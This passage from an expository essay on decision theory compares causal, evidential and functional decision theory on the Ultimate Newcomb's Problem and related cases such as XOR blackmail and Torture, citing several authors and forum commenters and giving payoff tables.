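Schwarz denies that long-run earnings show which act is rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. In comments from January 2019, he agreed that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but rejected this as a test of the right theory. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. When the two numbers match, applying his test means taking the match as given and ignoring why Omega chose its number, so CDT earns $1,000 more. Schwarz admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

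It would help if both sides defined what they were measuring. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes imagining that someone enforces a theory across a whole population, for instance through education, and then measuring the results. If everyone learns their theory before Omega predicts, the results are the averages above, and FDT comes first. If they learn it only after seeing a match, when both numbers are already fixed, two-boxers earn $1,000 more. Both versions can be made precise, so the disagreement is about which one is relevant to a player who is already looking at a match.

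A causalist might also object that a single choice shouldn't depend on thousands of other rounds. Neal, who defends two-boxing in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, stipulates that only the money from the present episode counts. But the averages still apply to a single round, because they are also the player's expected earnings before seeing any numbers. The dispute is over whether that expectation still matters once the player has seen them.

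Neal makes an exception for nearly perfect predictors, which he thinks could work only by simulating the player's thoughts. A player who might be the simulation can influence the prediction, so he argues that CDT recommends one-boxing in the original problem. His argument seems to apply to matching numbers too. If Omega is testing a composite match on a simulated player, one-boxing makes Omega choose a prime instead, and the real player collects $3,000,000 rather than $2,001,000. CDT's usual recommendation to two-box therefore assumes that the player isn't the simulation.

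Even CDT recommends committing to one-boxing before the prediction. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, but he thinks people who made the commitment would then carry it out like automatons, without making a decision when the time came. On his view, a rational agent might end up one-boxing but could never rationally decide to.

He also doubts that a disposition to one-box earns more in general. In a variant he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so habitual two-boxers get $1,001,000 and habitual one-boxers get $1,000. This $1,000,000 difference slightly exceeds the $999,000 that always one-boxing gains in a round of Yudkowsky's game, so a player who expected to face both games equally often would do better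 as a habitual two-boxer.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on behavior in the problem at hand. The Revenge fails this condition because the demon rewards behavior in a different problem. Schwarz considers it no less fair than the original, since both demons reward a disposition. The fairness condition does distinguish the two problems, but it doesn't establish which kind of demon a player is more likely to meet. One 2013 commenter pointed out that the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem isn't strictly fair either, since two people can each take both boxes and only the one who tried to factor the number gets hit by the trolley.

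## Why the choice is evidence about the lottery but does not control it

When the numbers match, the player's choice is nearly conclusive evidence about the lottery, but the lottery pays equally often whatever policy the player follows. This is possible because the choice correlates with the lottery's number for a different reason than it correlates with Omega's.

### Two correlations

Omega's prediction and the player's choice depend on the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this logical correlation to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although no signal passes between them. A cosmic ray might cause an error in one, but the correlation is strong enough that anyone imagining a different answer on one display should imagine it on the other as well. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this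 with a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

The lottery doesn't model the player, and its draw would have been the same whatever the player's procedure produced. When the two numbers match, the lottery's number correlates with the choice only because matching numbers must both be prime or both be composite.

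This is a selection effect, which is easier to see with coins. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a third person records the result only when the coins match. In the record, heads on one coin always goes with heads on the other. But if someone turned over the first coin of a matching pair before the third person looked, the second coin would stay the same, and the third person would not record the result.

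The same thing happens with matches. Suppose the lottery draws 500 primes and 500 composites in 1,000 rounds, and Omega produces a match in a tenth of the rounds where an accurate prediction allows one. Ignoring Omega's rare errors, the rounds come out like this:

| Rounds out of 1,000 | Always one-box | Two-box only on a match |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery draws a prime, numbers match | 50 | 0 |
| Lottery draws a prime, numbers differ | 450 | 500 |
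| Lottery draws a composite, numbers match | 0 | 50 |
| Lottery draws a composite, numbers differ | 500 | 450 |
| Lottery pays | 500 | 500 |

Both players see 50 matches and win the lottery 500 times. The constant one-boxer loses the lottery in every round with a match, while the other player wins it in every such round. In the 950 rounds where the numbers differ, the constant one-boxer therefore wins 500 times and the other player 450 times. Someone who looked only at those 950 rounds might conclude that two-boxing on a match lowers the chance of winning the lottery. That would be as mistaken as concluding from the matches alone that it raises the chance.

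A commenter on *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* said that the only effect of two-boxing on a match is to "move the coincidences to coincide with winning the lottery", which costs nearly a million dollars per coincidence. In the discussion of *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, linkhyrule5's sequel, another commenter explained this in terms of probabilities. The player controls the probability that the lottery's number is composite *given a match*, which goes from 0 to 1 in the table, but not the overall probability, which stays at one half. Average earnings over all rounds weight each outcome by its overall probability, so the probability given a match is the wrong one to maximize.

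One of the 2013 two-boxers faced the objection that the same logic would tell people not to chew gum in a standard problem where a gene causes both throat abscesses and a liking for gum, while gum itself protects against abscesses. The two-boxer replied that people can tell their inclination to chew gum apart from their decision to chew it, whereas Omega's prediction is based on the whole decision process. That is a good reason to treat Omega's number differently from the gene, but it doesn't apply to the lottery number, which doesn't depend on the player at all. If anything, the lottery is further removed from the choice than the gene is, because the gene makes chewing and abscesses correlate across the whole population, while the lottery number correlates with the choice only in rounds where it matches Omega's number.

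### Controlling arithmetic

In 2013, several readers two-boxed because they thought doing so could make the number composite. One did so "under the bizarre theory that I can thereby cause the number to be composite", then checked and found that the number, 1033, was prime. A user named khafra called this "trying to ambiently control basic arithmetic".

The word "ambiently" has a technical background in ambient decision theory. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes it as a variant of updateless decision theory, a family of theories in which agents avoid ruling out possibilities that their decisions can still affect. It emphasizes that an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition picks out. linkhyrule5 referred readers to Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs*, which explains how an agent might control a program that takes no inputs. Such a program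 always gives the same output, but if computing that output involves computing the agent's decision, the agent can treat the output as depending on the decision.

Omega's number fits this description well. What "the number Omega displays" refers to depends on the player's procedure, while "1033" refers to the same number whatever the player does. Likewise, someone who has seven coins and spends one is left with an even number of coins, but has not made the number seven even. The player influences whether Omega's number is prime by influencing which number Omega displays.

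One commenter wrote Omega's number as Omega(today, my decision) and the lottery's as Lottery(today). They expected to keep control over Omega's number even after learning that the two were equal, and so took both boxes. This is a mistake because, in their own notation, the decision is an input to Omega's number but not to the lottery's, and the two being equal today doesn't change that. In *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, Soares similarly says that the equality misleads a follower of EDT into believing that they control whether the lottery pays.

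Holding 1033 fixed while imagining a different choice can also require imagining a mathematical falsehood. Suppose that Omega never makes mistakes, and that a player sees 1033 in both places and one-boxes. If the same player had two-boxed, Omega would have shown a composite number, so for 1033 to stay in both places it would have to be composite, but it is prime. One commenter thought the problem might be more interesting with the number 7, because the inconsistency would be easier to see. Similarly, a two-boxer who sees a composite number and imagines one-boxing would have to imagine that the number is prime.

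Followers of CDT avoid the falsehood by supposing that Omega got this prediction wrong, and followers of FDT by supposing that Omega displayed a different number. Followers of EDT consider only what they should believe after learning of their choice, not what would have happened. If they don't know whether 1033 is prime, they can consistently consider both answers, as they could for a coin that has already landed under a cup. So they needn't believe that they control arithmetic. They take both boxes because they would be glad to learn that they had, though in this problem a belief in control would lead to the same act.

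A defender of FDT can't dismiss control over arithmetic just because mathematical facts are fixed. The output of a given procedure on given inputs is also a mathematical fact, and an agent using FDT considers what would follow if that output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false. In 2013, one two-boxer argued that anyone who accepts timeless reasoning about predictions should also accept it about "fundamental mathematical facts". I think the right reply is that FDT lets a fact vary only if it depends on the output of the agent's procedure, as Omega's prediction does and the primality of 1033 does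 not.

According to the commenter who distinguished the two probabilities, if Omega predicts accurately, a player disposed to two-box on seeing 1033 twice makes that situation impossible but does not change the number. Two-boxing there would imply that 1033, a prime, is composite.

### The termite letter

XOR blackmail separates evidence from control in a similar way. In that problem, a homeowner receives a letter from a predictor saying that the homeowner will pay $1,000 or has termites, but not both. Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention the lottery when they present it, so the comparison rests only on the structure of the two problems. Receiving the letter corresponds to seeing a match, termites to a prime lottery number, and paying to two-boxing, since each is the act that comes with better news.

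Suppose 100 of 1,000 homes have termites. If every homeowner is disposed to pay, the predictor sends letters to the 900 homes without termites. If every homeowner is disposed to refuse, it sends letters to the 100 homes with them. Either way, 100 homes have termites. When the homeowners are disposed to pay, a letter means that a home has no termites, but they lose an extra $900,000 in total, or an average of $900 per home.

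EDT recommends paying because, given the letter, the probability of termites is 0 for someone who pays and 1 for someone who refuses. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but they disagree about what would have happened if the person had paid. A follower of CDT who has refused and has termites would think that the letter would still have come and the predictor would have been wrong, while a follower of FDT would think that the letter would never have come. Similarly, a follower of CDT thinks the match would still have occurred if they had chosen differently, while a follower of FDT thinks it would not have.

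CDT agrees with FDT about the letter but with EDT about the match. Getting the better news costs $1,000 in the first case, because it requires paying the predictor. In the second, it requires two-boxing, which earns $1,000 once the numbers are fixed. FDT also has a stronger reason to one-box than to refuse to pay. In the termite problem, someone disposed to pay loses only $1,000 for each letter, but someone disposed to two-box on a match loses Omega's million whenever that disposition produces a match.

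### Managing the news

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think he chose the wrong example, which was one-boxing in the original Newcomb's problem. FDT also recommends one-boxing there, but not because one-boxing is good news.

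They explain the difference by dividing the facts into those the agent influences and those it doesn't. When comparing options, CDT and FDT keep the probabilities of the uninfluenced facts fixed, while EDT adjusts them to fit each act. CDT and FDT disagree only about which facts the agent influences, because FDT holds that the agent's procedure also influences accurate predictions. When the two numbers match, both theories treat the lottery's number as uninfluenced, while EDT lets the act change its probability.

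Isaacs and Levinstein offer a new case called Torture to show what is wrong with EDT. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John (tails) or release him unharmed (heads). Before acting on the result, they put him through two rounds, in each of which a light flashes red or green. The light is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory of each round after it ends. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

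John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should put the chance of torture at 90%. If he pays, he may already be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails and his estimate falls to between 50% and 90%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay. Under CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar, because paying has no effect on the coin.

This calculation depends on a disputed assumption about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in a random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. The chance of torture is then about 87% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't, and EDT still recommends paying.

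Defenders of EDT often point out that one-boxers get rich in the original Newcomb's problem. But in Torture, people who pay suffer just as often as people who don't. They suffer less often *per red light* only because they have paid to see more red lights. This closely resembles the lottery game, where a player who two-boxes on a match earns more per match without winning the lottery any more often. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail also supports Lewis's charge, but they prefer Torture because it needs no extraordinary predictor and John tampers with the signal directly.

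Isaacs and Levinstein report that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, would reserve the term "ostrich-like" for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend such pills. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, but reply that paying in Torture is a mistake whatever one calls it.

Ellery Eells's "tickle defense" of EDT doesn't help here either. Eells argued that agents can feel the beliefs and desires behind an act before they perform it, so they learn nothing new from the act. In Torture, the light depends on what John chooses, so his choice is informative whatever he feels beforehand. The defense might work when the numbers match, since a player who could feel a strong inclination to two-box might already infer that the number was composite. But this player would still take both boxes, because two-boxing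 would then look $1,000 better for the same reason it does to a follower of CDT.

### When the game happens only on a match

One 2013 commenter agreed that one-boxing is best for someone who will play many rounds, but thought that guaranteeing a match in the description gives the player "some hidden control, via the thought experiment itself". Another commenter, wedrifid, responded to a similar worry that he doesn't base his choices on which situations authors like to write about. The match in the post is an accident that Yudkowsky chose to describe, and the thousands of ordinary rounds still count.

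In linkhyrule5's sequel, Omega promises to leave this game out of its simulations for other games. The promise changes little by itself, because Omega still predicts what the player will do in this one. But linkhyrule5 explained in the comments that the game was supposed to take place only when Omega's number and the lottery number match. In that case, whether two-boxing is better depends on what happens on the days without a game.

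Suppose that the lottery draws a composite with probability p each day, and that Omega holds the game whenever it can use the lottery's number and still predict correctly. One-boxers then play only on days when the lottery draws a prime, and two-boxers only on days when it draws a composite. Ignoring errors, their average earnings per day are:

| On days without a game | Always one-box | Always two-box | Two-boxing earns more if |
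|---|---|---|---|
| The lottery pays nothing | $1,000,000 × (1 − p) | $2,001,000 × p | p is above about 0.333 |
| The lottery pays as usual | $1,000,000 + $1,000,000 × p | $2,001,000 × p | p is above about 0.999 |

With equal numbers of primes and composites, two-boxing earns $1,000,500 a day in both rows. One-boxing earns $500,000 if the lottery pays only when there is a game, and $1,500,000 if it pays regardless. If the lottery drew from all the whole numbers near 1033, p would be about 0.86, since roughly one in seven of them is prime. The same choice would still earn more in each row.

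Two-boxing wins in the first row even though the player controls neither arithmetic nor the draw. As a commenter told linkhyrule5, two-boxing works because it makes Omega more likely to let the player in on days when the lottery has drawn a composite. In the second row, the player would have collected the $2 million on those days anyway, so being let in adds only the $1,000 in box A.

A reader of Soares's version suggested that Omega might wait for a day when the numbers matched and hold the game then, so that everyone would eventually play once. If only that day's lottery paid, one-boxers would get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $2,001,000, provided that the lottery sometimes drew each kind of number. The reader concluded that players could then act as though they affected the lottery's number, even though the draw was random. They would actually affect which day Omega chose.

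### When Omega's number affects the prize

In Heighn's 2022 variant, the player's choice does influence the lottery prize. Omega's number and the lottery's number are both between 1 and 1,000. Omega reverses its original rule, putting a composite number worth $1 million in box B if it predicts one-boxing and a prime worth nothing if it predicts two-boxing. The lottery pays $4 million only if both numbers are prime. In a second version, the prize is $8 million.

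A predicted one-boxer gets a composite from Omega and so can't win the lottery. A predicted two-boxer gets a prime and wins whenever the lottery's number is also prime. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, so this happens with probability 0.168. Ignoring Omega's 1% error rate, which doesn't change the order, the averages are:

| Lottery prize | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $673,000 |
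| $8,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,345,000 |

Of these two policies, one-boxing is better for the smaller prize and two-boxing is better for the larger, with the switch at a prize of about $5.95 million. Dagon, a commenter, got nearly the same averages for two-boxing using a slightly different range of numbers. In Yudkowsky's problem, no lottery prize could cause such a switch between always one-boxing and always two-boxing, because the lottery pays both kinds of player equally often. In this variant, the lottery's number is still random, but the player's procedure influences Omega's number, which helps determine whether the lottery pays.

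A player who can see the lottery's number might do better still by two-boxing only when it is prime. If Omega knows that number before choosing its own and predicts accurately, this policy averages about $1.50 million with the smaller prize and $2.18 million with the larger. Heighn doesn't specify whether Omega knows the number. In the post's example, the lottery has drawn 536, which is composite, so a player following this policy would one-box in both versions.
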